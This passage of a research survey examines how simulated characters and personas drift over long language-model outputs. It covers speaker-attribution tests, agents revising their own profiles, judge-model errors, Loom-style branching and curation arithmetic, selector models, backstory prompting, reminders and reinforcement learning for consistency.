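A change of −0.448 is a drop of about 45 percentage points. If the classifier had recognised 60 per cent of the judges' turns at the opening, it would have recognised about 15 per cent at the close.

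That figure is an extreme. The same model in the same set-up changed by −0.14 on average across the three bodies, so its changes on the school board and the council must have averaged roughly zero. Each value may also be based on few turns. The simulation's clock advances one minute per utterance plus a minute for every 100 words, so an hour-long hearing contains fewer than sixty utterances, and each tenth of it fewer than six.

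Across all models, bodies and tag settings, fine-tuning reduced the average size of the change from 0.128 to 0.080, and the change got smaller in 12 of 18 matched comparisons. These averages ignore the sign, so a speaker who becomes more recognisable counts as much as one who becomes less so. With fine-tuned models, the change was often positive. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this is because the models were trained to write each turn from the dialogue before it, and there is little dialogue early in a simulation.

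The score depends on how accurately the classifier identifies speakers. On real speech, its F1, which combines missed and mistaken identifications and is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.15 for one judge to 0.79 for the chair of the school board. Four speakers with an F1 below 0.5 were excluded, although the paper's table lists a fifth at 0.49. Speakers may also be harder to recognise late in a meeting, because meetings tend to end in votes and thanks, and "All in favour?" sounds much the same from anyone. Running the classifier on the first and last tenths of the real meetings would show how much recognition falls without simulation.

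Attribution detects a failure that a simpler plausibility test can miss. The paper also reports scores from classifiers trained separately for each person to check whether a line could plausibly be theirs, and these scores drifted less, and more erratically. A board whose seven members all talk like one polite official can pass this test even though nobody could tell the members apart. Human readers also had trouble with short extracts. Crowd workers shown four turns at a time picked out the simulated meetings only about 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

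Luo and Laban tried a related test on whole conversations. They embedded everything the client said in each conversation and checked whether the most similar other conversation came from the same persona. It did in 50 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which models were talking, against 2 per cent when they shuffled the persona labels. But each persona comes with a problem to discuss, so two conversations may match because both are about a tenancy dispute, even if the client doesn't sound like the same person in both.

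An invented character such as Mrs Pell has no real speech to train a classifier on. The classifier could instead learn from the opening pages of many rollouts with different landladies, then guess which landlady is speaking in later pages. It would need only the text, without questions or a description of her. It would miss changes in what she knows or wants if her style stayed the same, for example if she acquired a medical degree but still spoke in clipped sentences.

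### Letting the character rewrite itself

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether characters change their descriptions of themselves. It places 25 agents, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, on a grid where water is scarce. Each agent starts with a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and the profiles range from deeply helpful to ruthless. The software keeps the original profile fixed and gives the agent an editable copy. The agent scores each new memory for importance, and when the total reaches a set threshold, the model sees both profiles and decides whether to revise the copy.

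The software also records the current profile at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has just changed it. A program then compares the original list of moral boundaries with the later one. It treats two lines as the same boundary only if their wording is nearly identical, so a boundary that the agent thoroughly rewrites counts as one removal and one addition.

In runs of 40 time steps, five of the 25 agents changed their profiles when the threshold was 40, two when it was 80 and one when it was 150. These differences come mostly from the design, because a lower threshold gives agents more chances to revise. In nine longer runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 boundaries. Of these, 27 concerned self-deception, including "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

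The most interesting pattern is that ruthless characters added rules, but there were no agents without personas for comparison, so three explanations predict the same result. If a ruthless agent adds a rule against harming others, hardship may have changed the character, or the model's training to be helpful may have shown through the role. The prompt, which displays the old and new profiles side by side, may also have led the model to write a story of moral growth.

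A control would run agents without a persona in the same world under the same prompts. If those agents write rules against harm just as often, the ruthless agent's new rule probably reflects the model's default behavior rather than adaptation. If they rarely do, the role or its circumstances had some effect. Ng and colleagues say they need this control but have not run it. It would not isolate the effect of the prompt, so they also propose another version that hides the original profile.

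The pattern is also modest once someone reads the rules. In one run, the ruthless group gained a net nine boundaries by raw count, but one after the researchers merged paraphrases and kept only rules that protect other people. One person made the manual corrections to that sorting. The agents also had to live long enough to reflect, and one, Hale, died before doing so in six of his nine runs. A revised profile is only a text about the character, and the study did not establish that an agent with a new rule behaves differently.

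### What else can look like drift

Language models do much of the scoring in this field, and their errors can change a conclusion. Luo and Laban checked one such judge, Qwen-max, against human annotators on echoing, in which a speaker drops its own role and talks like its partner. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each labeled as containing any echoing.

| Client / adviser | Usual transcript: judge | Usual transcript: people | Relabelled lines: judge | Relabelled lines: people |
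|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini / GPT-4o-mini | 76 | 82 | 7.2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini / DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64 | 63 | 24 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 / DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32 | 41 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen-Plus / Qwen-Plus | 16 | 19 | 7.2 | 0 |

With the usual transcript, the judge slightly undercounted echoing in most pairings. With relabelled lines, it reported echoing in up to 24 per cent of conversations where human annotators found none. For two DeepSeek models, echoing fell modestly from 32 to 22 per cent by the judge's count, but to zero by the annotators' count. The human zeros are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text says that annotators read all the relabelled conversations, while the caption says that they read only those the judge had flagged. Either way, the annotators rejected every flag. Like ConStory-Bench's checker, the judge can make rare failures look common.

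A change of topic can also register as a change of person. Two debaters who move on from school uniforms to police powers will use different words, and the embedding of anything they say will move with them. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had post-trained models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Before comparing responses, they subtracted the average embedding of all responses on the same topic:

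$$x_i = e_i - \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{j \in I_k} e_j$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of one response and $I_k$ is the set of responses on topic $k$. What remains should reflect the model, its role and the stage of the conversation. The subtraction removes fixed differences between topics. It doesn't remove a change of subject within a debate, so a conversation that wanders still seems to drift.

Debates between two copies of the same model started in the same region for every model but ended in different regions for different models. The same thing happened when Ko and Geiping removed the supporting and opposing roles and called both sides discussants. Repeated runs of selected debates also ended near where the earlier runs had. Each model thus seems to have a default manner that long conversations settle into. A researcher who saw only one of these debates might instead attribute the change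 to the speakers' influence on each other or to the argument itself.

Their numerical evidence for separate regions is weaker than it looks. They divide the average squared distance between one model's final responses and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final responses, and treat a value above 1 as separation. All eight models in their table pass, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the squared distance $D^2$ between their centres plus the spread of each group, $W_A$ and $W_B$. The score is therefore

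$$\frac{D^2 + W_A + W_B}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{D^2 + W_B}{W_A}$$

which can never be below 1. Two groups with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are the better reason to believe in default regions.

When Ko and Geiping paired different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced by its partners. So a score from a chat between two copies of one model, as in the 2024 experiment with LLaMA-2-chat-70B, combines the model's default manner with the effect of a partner that shares it. A partner from another model family might have produced more or less drift.

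### Measuring a base model

A researcher can put a question to a chatbot playing Mrs Pell, but a base model has no turn in which to answer, so the question has to be part of the story. If the lodger asks what worries her, she may say "Dogs" and leave the room. That answer is in character but so short that its embedding is nearly useless. If an interviewer asks, the text becomes an interview, where people talk more than a landlady would to her lodger.

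Asking a character about her past also gives the model evidence about it. Suppose the odds that she was once a surgeon are 1 to 9 after page 1 and 1 to 4 after page 12, and that a line asking about surgery is five times as likely in stories where she was one. Asking raises the probability from 10 to 36 per cent on page 1 and from 20 to 56 per cent on page 12, which doubles the measured change from 10 points to 20. The ratio of the odds is 2.25 with or without the question, so odds are safer to compare, provided the question is equally strong evidence at both points. The researcher should also ask it in a copy of the text and discard the copy afterwards, as Li and colleagues did with chatbots. Reading the model's probability for a fixed sentence about her past avoids the need for an answer.

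Little work directly measures drift over length in true base models. The closest studies test whether a base model can keep one persona consistent throughout a survey. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) gave pretrained models a long life story followed by survey questions. It reports consistency scores up to 27 per cent better and answer distributions up to 18 per cent closer to those of human respondents. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) found that longer life stories brought simulated answers closer to people's, and that using a language model to check the stories for signs of more than one person also helped. Both results suggest that a coherent opening matters, but neither study measures how a speaker changes as the text gets longer.

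Merrill and Srivastava's fine-tuned models may be a useful stand-in for base models, since they learned to predict what a named person says next in a transcript, much as a base model predicts the next words of any document. The speakers they simulated often became easier to recognise as the meeting went on. The paper calls its untuned models "pretrained", but it steered them with system prompts, and GPT-OSS has had post-training, so the prompt-only drops of 30 to 45 points can't be read as base-model results. The simulations also kept only the last 1,024 tokens of conversation but always included the description of each speaker. A base-model story has no such fixed description unless someone adds one.

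Li and colleagues offer one reason to expect less drift from a base model. In one attention head of LLaMA-2-7B, the share of attention on the opening instruction stayed roughly level while the model wrote a turn, then dropped sharply when the other speaker's turn arrived. They note that a plain language model extending a text is like a chatbot within a single turn. If the lost attention causes the drift, a narrator should change less over one long stretch of narration than a chatbot does in conversation with another. But they observed only that attention and consistency decline together, each measured in a different model. The lodger's story is also full of other people's dialogue, which may have the same effect as another speaker's turn.

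An exact predictor would change its characters as often as human authors do, so zero drift is the wrong target. The same classifier or rating scale could be applied to the first and last chapters of several hundred published novels. A base model's characters would be drifting too much only if they changed more than the characters in those novels.

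## What does choosing among several continuations change?

To get a steadier character than a single rollout provides, a person can sample several continuations at each point and keep the one that suits the story. AI Dungeon players did something similar when they retried a reply. A branching interface makes this the normal way of writing and also stores the continuations the person doesn't choose.

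### Loom and its tree

The best-known branching interface is Loom, which janus introduced in the blog post "Language models are multiverse generators". The post compares a language model to the laws of physics in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe (*Link to Language models are multiverse generators*). *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, which introduces a collection of janus's writing, explains the branching without physics. Its explanation amounts to the mixture of speakers, in that several futures remain open because the text so far rarely identifies the one process that wrote it.

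Loom stores a text as a tree. Each node holds a stretch of text, and its children are alternative continuations of everything from the root down to that node. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The person writes an opening, which becomes the root.
2. The software samples several continuations of the opening and adds each one as a child.
3. The person reads the children, moves to one of them and samples again from there. The model's input is now the opening plus the chosen child, so the other children have no effect on what follows.
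4. If the story goes wrong, the person returns to an earlier node and either takes a different child or samples new ones.

According to socketteer's code page for *loom*, a person can also edit a node in place, or save the edited text as a new sibling and keep the original. Another command steps through the alternatives to a single token, so someone who doesn't want Mrs Pell to say "suture" can swap in another word that the model might have produced there. Loom also has a hidden memory, which can differ from node to node. As in AI Dungeon, a reader may therefore not see all the text that kept the character consistent.

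*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a GPT-3 writing interface of this kind, with one view for reading a single path and another for looking at the whole tree. It also discusses adaptive branching, which forks the tree where the model spreads its probability over several words. Where only one next word is plausible, forcing a fork produces either copies or nonsense.

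Later tools keep the same procedure. *Loom plugin for Obsidian* describes a version for the note-taking program Obsidian that samples a set number of continuations from any point in a note with one keystroke. In *First Cloth* (2026), the first text from a tool called coloom, a person wrote half a sentence about a human and a machine sitting at a loom, and the base model of GPT-4 supplied two branches. The model's most likely next word was "working", with a log-probability of −1.88, so even that word would appear in only about 15 per cent of rollouts. The tree has four nodes, each labelled with its writer, and the last is by Claude.

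### The arithmetic of choosing

Reynolds and McDonell describe a passive workflow in which the person writes nothing and keeps the text coherent "through curation alone". A simple calculation shows why this can work.

Suppose a story has 20 segments of about a paragraph each, and each sampled segment keeps Mrs Pell in character with probability 0.8 if she has been in character so far. A single rollout then keeps her in character throughout with probability $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2 per cent. Now suppose the software samples four independent continuations of each segment, and the person always picks one that is in character if there is one. A segment fails only if all four continuations fail, which has probability $0.2^4 = 0.0016$. She then stays in character for the whole story with probability $0.9984^{20}$, or about 97 per cent.

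Choosing among continuations helps because the person can reject a bad segment before it enters the context. Sampling complete rollouts until one is good would take about 87 rollouts on average, or some 1,700 segments, while choosing among four continuations at each segment takes 80 segments. If the person chooses less often, among four continuations that are each four segments long, the success rate falls from 97 to 52 per cent, although the model writes just as much text.

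In the same example, the chooser adds little information. Picking one of four options conveys at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so 20 choices convey at most 40 bits. Staying in character happens in 1.2 per cent of rollouts, so selecting for it takes $\log_2(1/0.012)$, or about 6.4 bits. That leaves up to nearly 34 bits for other choices, such as the plot, the jokes, or whether Mrs Pell is a widow.

### When four samples aren't enough

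The software draws each sample from a node separately, using the same text, so the samples are independent. But the calculation goes wrong when the success rate differs between nodes. Suppose half the segments are easy, with a success rate of 0.98, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.62. The average is still 0.8, but with four samples the story now stays in character only 81 per cent of the time, because nearly all the failures come from the hard nodes. In the extreme case, Mrs Pell has already become a surgeon on page 6, every continuation treats her as one, and no number of samples will help. The person then has to go back to page 5, so returning to an earlier node matters as much as choosing among samples.

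Independent samples can also be similar. Kang and colleagues sampled eight continuations of each of 1,024 Reddit conversations and computed the Vendi score, which estimates how many of the eight differ in meaning. The score was between 6.2 and 6.5 for base models but 3.3 for the post-trained Qwen3-14B, so someone choosing among eight of that model's replies has about three distinct options.

The person's judgement matters more than the number of samples. Suppose the chooser takes the first continuation that looks right but fails to notice a quarter of the bad ones. Each accepted segment then has a 94 per cent chance of being in character (0.8/(0.8 + 0.05)), and the whole story has a 30 per cent chance. Sampling forty continuations instead of four would change almost nothing, because the chooser would still mistake some bad continuations for good ones. The automatic checker in ConStory-Bench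 found 55 per cent of the errors that researchers had planted. A chooser with that detection rate would keep Mrs Pell in character for the whole story about 12 per cent of the time.

Some faults show up only across several segments. If the lodger forgets why he took the room, each page of wallpapering is still acceptable on its own. The person choosing can repair this if they remember the attic. In the earlier example, after three pages without a mention of the goal, the next page had a 32 per cent chance of mentioning it. With four candidates for that page, at least one would mention it 79 per cent of the time, and choosing that one would make the goal more likely to come up again later.

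### How much of the character comes from the chooser

A chooser can also create a trait that the model would rarely have produced. In the example of the retired surgeon, about 40 per cent of single rollouts contain a clinical word in Mrs Pell's first twenty lines. If the software offers four versions of every line and the person takes a clinical one whenever it appears, the figure rises to 87 per cent. One clinical word also makes another more likely. If her first line contains one, the next set of four versions has a 39 per cent chance of containing another.

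Someone who prefers the plain landlady can make the surgeon practically disappear by avoiding clinical lines, since they would have to accept one only if all four versions contained one. The two people would end up with two different but consistent women from the same page and model, and a reader couldn't tell from either story that the surgeon's starting weight was one in ten. A curated text is good evidence of what a model can produce but poor evidence of what it usually produces.

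The base model code-davinci-002 wrote nearly all of janus's essay *Language Ex Machina*, from the first heading on, while janus chose among its continuations in Loom and made occasional small edits. Janus presents the essay as an example of "cyborgism", the use of language models to extend a researcher's own thinking. A reader argued in the comments that the human choosing the branches was still the main force behind the essay. Janus agreed that the content was largely janus's own, "even though I wrote almost none of the words", and said that most of the ideas were too close to janus's to be there by accident.

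Choosing one of four continuations supplies at most 2 bits per segment, but it can still steer what the text is about. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Reddit replies sampled from the base version of Mistral Small 24B had a perplexity of about 17, or roughly 4 bits per token. At that rate, a 100-token segment carries about 400 bits. Most of these determine details such as which synonym to use, but the chooser can use both bits to select the passage's subject. Over 20 segments, these choices can supply 40 bits, enough to pick out one path in a trillion.

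The essay also shows that choosing among continuations preserves only the features the chooser wants to keep. It opens as a sober discussion of programs and language by an "I" who has built a model called Echo. Later a figure called "(analyst)" appears in the third person, reminders beginning "TODO" interrupt the argument, and the reader becomes a "you" who walks into the archives of a museum. By the definitions used for Mrs Pell's story, these changes are narrator slippage and genre shift, even though a person approved the text piece by piece. Janus was looking for certain concepts and let the narrator change. Janus also knowingly kept links that lead nowhere, and several readers identified a quotation attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman as fake.

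Readers need to see the rejected branches to know how the model usually behaves. Loom can save the whole tree as a file, so a writer could publish it with the finished story, and readers could count how many continuations at each node kept Mrs Pell in character. That count would slightly overstate how often the model keeps her in character without a chooser, because every set of siblings follows well-chosen text. Estimating the unattended rate requires rollouts in which nobody chooses among continuations.

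### Letting a second model choose

Kang and colleagues replace the person with another language model. Their tandem method has a base model write several candidates, $u^{(1)}$ to $u^{(N)}$, for the next utterance of the person it is simulating. An instruction-tuned model, the selector, then returns

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u}\; s(u, c)$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far and $s(u,c)$ is the selector's score for how well a candidate fits it. The selector has to return a candidate word for word. If it could rewrite the line, the Assistant's style would come back in.

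The selector can choose in two ways. It can write a plan of what the person believes, wants and intends to do next, then score the candidates against that plan. Or it can go down the list and take the first candidate that meets every item in a set of criteria. The second method should add less of the selector's own bias. When it finds an acceptable line, it keeps the base model's proportions among acceptable lines. Always taking the highest-scoring line shifts those proportions toward the selector's preferences, and the shift grows with the number of candidates.

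The experiments use five collections of conversations:

- Reddit threads, with 1,024 conversations to continue.
- WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, two sets of logs from people talking to chatbots, with 1,024 each.
- MultiWOZ, in which people look for restaurants and sights in Cambridge, with 807 turns to fill.
- DialOp, in which two people plan a trip, with 306.

Each model wrote eight continuations of every conversation. The paper names seven pairs of a base model and its post-trained version, and its full tables cover all but the Mistral 7B pair.

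On the first three collections, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text, except for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat. Base models did much worse on the two collections where people have a task to finish, scoring 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp. Speakers in these conversations have to keep pursuing a goal, so a selector has the most room to help there.

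The table compares the base version of Mistral Small 24B writing alone with the same model writing candidates that Qwen3-14B chooses from. The last two columns give the Vendi score for eight continuations.

| Collection | MAUVE, base alone | MAUVE, tandem | Vendi, base alone | Vendi, tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.97 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
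| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.87 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The selector helped a lot on MultiWOZ but barely helped elsewhere. The gain also depended on which model generated the candidates. Using the base version of Qwen3-14B to generate them, with the same selector, lowered the MultiWOZ score from 0.71 to 0.40. The paper's full tables don't support the claim in its abstract that tandem models achieve the best overall accuracy and diversity.

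The selector reduced variety in all five collections. On WildChat, the tandem's lines were less varied than those of the instruction-tuned Mistral (5.1 against 5.5), so selection seems to bring back some of the sameness that post-training causes. The results also depend on the candidates. When the post-trained Qwen3-14B both wrote and chose the candidates, MAUVE was 0.73 on Reddit and 0.10 on MultiWOZ.

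The clearest result in favour of the tandem method concerns the functions of users' turns, such as informing, requesting or thanking. Kang and colleagues used a classifier to label each user turn in MultiWOZ by function, counted how often each sequence of three turns occurred, and measured how far these frequencies diverged from those in the human conversations, with zero meaning a perfect match. The tandem scored 0.280, the Mistral base model alone 0.330, and Qwen3-14B, a post-trained reasoning model, 0.389. Post-training doesn't always hurt on this measure, since the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.310, better than any base model on its own.

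In one printed example, a selector missed a factual error. A Reddit user is defending his favourite character in the video game Team Fortress 2, and has just explained that he uses the jetpack. The selector then chose a line in which his secondary weapon is a rocket launcher. The jetpack fills that slot in the game, so he can't carry both. The line has the right tone, and the selector had the whole exchange in its input. This is a single example, but plausible-sounding errors of this kind keep a selector's reliability below 100 per cent.

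### One turn at a time

Kang and colleagues introduce the tandem method partly to counter the loss of a speaker's intentions over long contexts, but they don't measure that loss in their main experiments or appendices. Every test stops a real conversation at one of the human's turns and has the model write that turn. The three-turn sequences also contain only one simulated turn, with the others taken from the original. The model's input therefore never includes its own earlier lines, and the real speakers have kept the conversation on course up to the turn it writes. In DialOp and MultiWOZ, the prompt also states the person's goals at the top.

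Single-turn results are weak evidence about long conversations. If a simulated traveller does something out of character in 2 per cent of turns, the fault would be hard to see when comparing whole collections, yet only 36 per cent of 50-turn conversations would be free of it. The results also do not show that a selector would prevent characters from losing their goals, since no selector in these tests had to maintain a goal through text that the models had written.

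A test could have the base model play the traveller for a whole conversation, both alone and in tandem with the selector, then check whether the traveller still pursues its original goals in the late turns. A third arm could give the selector only the last few turns. If the traveller kept its goals longer in the tandem, but lost that advantage when the selector wasn't given the opening, the benefit would come from the selector using early turns that the base model neglects. If the restricted selector did just as well, the benefit would come from removing odd lines before they could influence the next one.

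## Which prompts and training methods keep a simulated person steady?

A selector that rejects bad lines doesn't change the model's estimate of who is speaking. Other methods try to improve that estimate so that fewer lines need rejecting. A fuller opening adds evidence about the latent speaker, $z$ in the mixture formula, before the simulated person has said anything. A reminder repeats that evidence later, when other text may have outweighed the opening. Training changes the network, which affects both the speakers it infers and the lines it generates for them.

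| Method | What it changes | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Life story before the conversation | Weight on each possible speaker at the start | Base |
| Samples of the person's own dialogue | The same, mostly through the person's manner of talking | Base and post-trained |
| Reminders during the conversation | The text just before the next line | Post-trained only |
| Reinforcement learning for consistency | The network's parameters | Post-trained only |

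### A life story or a list of traits

The common way to simulate a kind of person is to list traits such as age, education, income and party, but such a list fits many different people. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* cites work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that models given demographic labels tend to answer the way outsiders talk about the group. The mixture account would lead us to expect this, because a list of labels is what a pollster or a novelist taking notes would write, so the latent speaker is someone describing the person. A first-person life story makes the person being simulated the latent speaker.

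*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* introduced conditioning on a backstory in 2024, under the name Anthology. The method prompts a base model with "Tell me about yourself" at temperature 1 and places the answer before the researcher's questions. In one backstory, a narrator in their sixties remembers breakfasts of Kool-Aid with powdered milk, and a mother who spent the child's allowance on long-stemmed roses when the child would rather have had bread and milk. A list of traits might include the poverty but would be unlikely to include the roses, which are evidence about how this person feels about money and their mother.

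A rough count shows how much more a story can settle. Picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33 bits, and five yes-or-no traits supply at most 5. At 4 bits per token, roughly the rate for Reddit replies from one base model, a story of 2,500 tokens carries 10,000 bits. Most of them concern wording and incident, but if only 1 per cent bear on who is speaking, that is 100 bits. (How many of them the model uses is another matter.)

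Anthology calls instruction-tuned models completely unsuitable for writing backstories because their answers are short, evasive and vague. The paper bases this on the researchers' experience and gives no count.

### Interviews and a critic

Anthology couldn't reliably produce long stories from a single question. *Deep Binding* therefore has the base model answer a series of open questions, with all its earlier answers in the context. The questions come from the American Voices Project, an interview study run from Stanford. The resulting interviews average 2,500 tokens, and many reach 5,000, about ten times the length of a typical Anthology story.

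These interviews are long base-model rollouts, and they have the familiar problems. A narrator born and raised in California later claims to have always lived in another state. One interview includes a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds from an audio-sharing site, and others switch to web code. Sometimes the interviewee starts asking the questions.

A second, instruction-tuned model checks each answer, and the software samples again if the check fails. This critic rejects only strict factual contradictions and text that plainly doesn't belong, such as code, repeated questions or another speaker's comments. It doesn't check opinions or tone. If it also rejected odd people, the collection of 40,000 backstories would become more uniform.

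The test was whether a simulated Democrat or Republican views both parties as real ones do, including how each side believes the other sees it. An outsider's stereotype of a Republican would fail this test. The researchers scored the match with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one set into the other. If half of real people answer 1 and half answer 5, while every simulated person answers 3, the averages agree but the distance is 2. Interview backstories improved on earlier methods by up to 87 per cent on this measure.

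This evidence comes from base models, but it covers survey answers given right after a story. It shows that the story determines which speaker the model simulates, but not how long that speaker would last in a conversation. Later projects use the same method. *Anamnesis* adds a database of backstories that a researcher can balance by demographics, and *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) matches each participant in a human experiment to the closest simulated one and gives both the same prompts.

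Kang and colleagues argue that short samples of a person's own dialogue can serve the same purpose, and that the researcher can find out the demographics afterwards by asking the model. They cite how closely base models' next lines match real ones. But they compared kinds of model on the same dialogues, so they didn't isolate the effect of the person's own earlier lines. A sample of dialogue also constrains different traits than a story does. For example, "Rent's Friday. No dogs." is good evidence of Mrs Pell's manner but almost no evidence of whether she has been abroad.

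### Writing new facts back

Even a long backstory leaves some facts about a character undecided, and Kang and colleagues advise adding each one to the context once it is settled. Suppose Mrs Pell's backstory leaves a 70 per cent chance that she goes to church. One of the Pew Research Center questions used to test Anthology asks whether a decline in organised religion is good or bad for society. Say that 5 per cent of churchgoers like her would call the decline good, compared with 60 per cent of similar people who don't go to church.

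If the researcher asks about church and then about the decline in the same text, 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 per cent, of runs produce a woman who attends church and welcomes the decline. If each question goes to a fresh copy of the backstory, the answers are independent. Since 21.5 per cent of all answers welcome the decline, 0.7 × 0.215, or about 15 per cent, of the combined records describe such a woman. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the records join answers from different simulated people who share a backstory.

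Anthology asks its survey questions in series, which avoids the problem within a survey. For demographic traits, it instead samples each answer several times and records the proportions, to find out what the story leaves open.

Kang and colleagues point out that people write a great deal about what they intend to do, and that much of it never happens, so asking a simulated person about a future choice mostly yields an intention. They suggest setting the prompt just after the event and asking what the person did.

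### Reminders

An opening can lose influence as the conversation grows, and the simplest remedy is to repeat it. Leins and colleagues measured how much this helps in conversations between a friend and a simulated student with ADHD, varying when they intervened and what the intervention said. Each conversation had seven ratings, with higher ratings meaning that more of the assigned symptoms showed.

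On the fixed schedule, the software intervened after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. On the adaptive schedule, it intervened after any rating from the second to the sixth that differed from the first by about 4.3 points or more. It added either the whole persona description or a two-sentence reminder to keep to it. Another condition, with adaptive timing only, used a separate model as a monitor. The monitor received the persona, the last four messages and the 18 item scores with their starting values. It then wrote two to four sentences on which symptoms were showing too little or too much and how to correct that in the current scene. The friend never saw any of the added text, and the software removed it after the student's next reply.

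Each row below averages 200 conversations. The decline per rating runs from the second rating on, when interventions could start to work.

| Intervention | First rating | Last rating | Decline per rating | Cut in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
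| Whole persona, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

The 87 per cent figure covers only part of the decline. Without intervention the rating fell by about 20 points. Five steps of 2.39 account for 12 of them, and the rating lost the other 8 between the first two measurements, before any method could act. Over the whole conversation, the tailored instruction cut the loss from 19.9 points to 7.7, or about 61 per cent, and repeating the whole persona cut it by about a third.

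That early drop may also explain why adaptive timing did no better than the fixed schedule. An average fall of 8 points sets off a 4.3-point trigger almost at once, so in the typical conversation with adaptive short reminders, the software used all five opportunities to send one. Leins and colleagues say that their policy was not very selective and that a trigger can respond only after the drift has happened. They limit their negative result to this trigger.

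Repeating the whole persona worked better than the short reminder overall, though the difference wasn't significant for severe or moderate ADHD taken separately. The short reminder had no clear effect on the moderate persona. The benefit of repeating the persona wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, the rating rose by an average of 0.8 points in steps where the software had just repeated the persona and fell by 5.2 in steps where it hadn't, although that fall includes the early drop. The software deleted each message after one reply, so the message could affect later steps only through that reply.

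A word-for-word repeat of the first page would give an exact predictor almost no new evidence about Mrs Pell. So if repeating helps, the model was either underusing the earlier copy or treating the new one as an instruction. The models were all post-trained to follow instructions, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The tailored message did add new information about which traits had gone missing and what they would look like now.

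The monitor also worked from the same 18 items that the raters scored, an advantage that may not carry over. It may therefore have improved the score more than it improved the student, as Leins and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that the target was the student's own first rating, and that a persona can be stable but wrong.

They tested no base models. In a base-model story, a message to the model about its persona would be out of place, and the lodger might well remark on it. The nearest equivalent is a line of narration near the end of the context, such as one where the lodger notices that Mrs Pell has again answered him in two words. AI Dungeon's Author's Note works similarly.

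### Training for consistency

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used software that reminded the model of its role at every step and regenerated replies in which it forgot the role, but the simulated people still contradicted themselves. So they trained the model that plays the person and left its conversation partner fixed. The model played a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, or a patient in therapy.

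They used three measures of consistency, all of which rely on a judge, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Write $J(x,y)=1$ if the judge finds $y$ consistent with $x$ and 0 if not. For a persona description $P$ and lines $r_1,\dots,r_T$, prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that conflict with none of the person's earlier ones:

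$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\,\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

For the question-and-answer measure, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the description. The model answers them in character after each turn, and the score is the share of answers that match the description.

Line-to-line consistency can be high even when a simulated person contradicts their prompt. One persona, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability for a brewery. In his first line, he says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue, and every later line agrees with that. In two of the untrained models tested, line-to-line consistency rose with length while prompt-to-line consistency fell. Abdulhai and colleagues also explain that lines that contradict the prompt tend to be consistent with each other.

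The paper used prompt-to-line consistency as the training reward, which took little compute and agreed well with human ratings. Across all three measures, the judge agreed with people an average of 80 per cent of the time according to the paper's table and 77 per cent according to its text. People agreed with each other 73 or 69 per cent of the time.

They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 39,000 lines of simulated dialogue, then applied proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. In PPO, the model holds whole conversations, the judge scores each line, and training raises the probability of lines that score well. They compared this with the original model, fine-tuning alone, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from a fixed set of lines labelled good or bad. The scores measure prompt-to-line consistency.

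| Role | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Therapy patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

The abstract reports a reduction in inconsistency of over 55 per cent. That figure seems to come from the chat partner, whose consistency score rose by 58.5 per cent. The share of inconsistent lines fell by 95 per cent for the chat partner, 97 per cent for the student and 72 per cent for the patient. But ordinary fine-tuning achieved nearly all of the chat partner's reduction.

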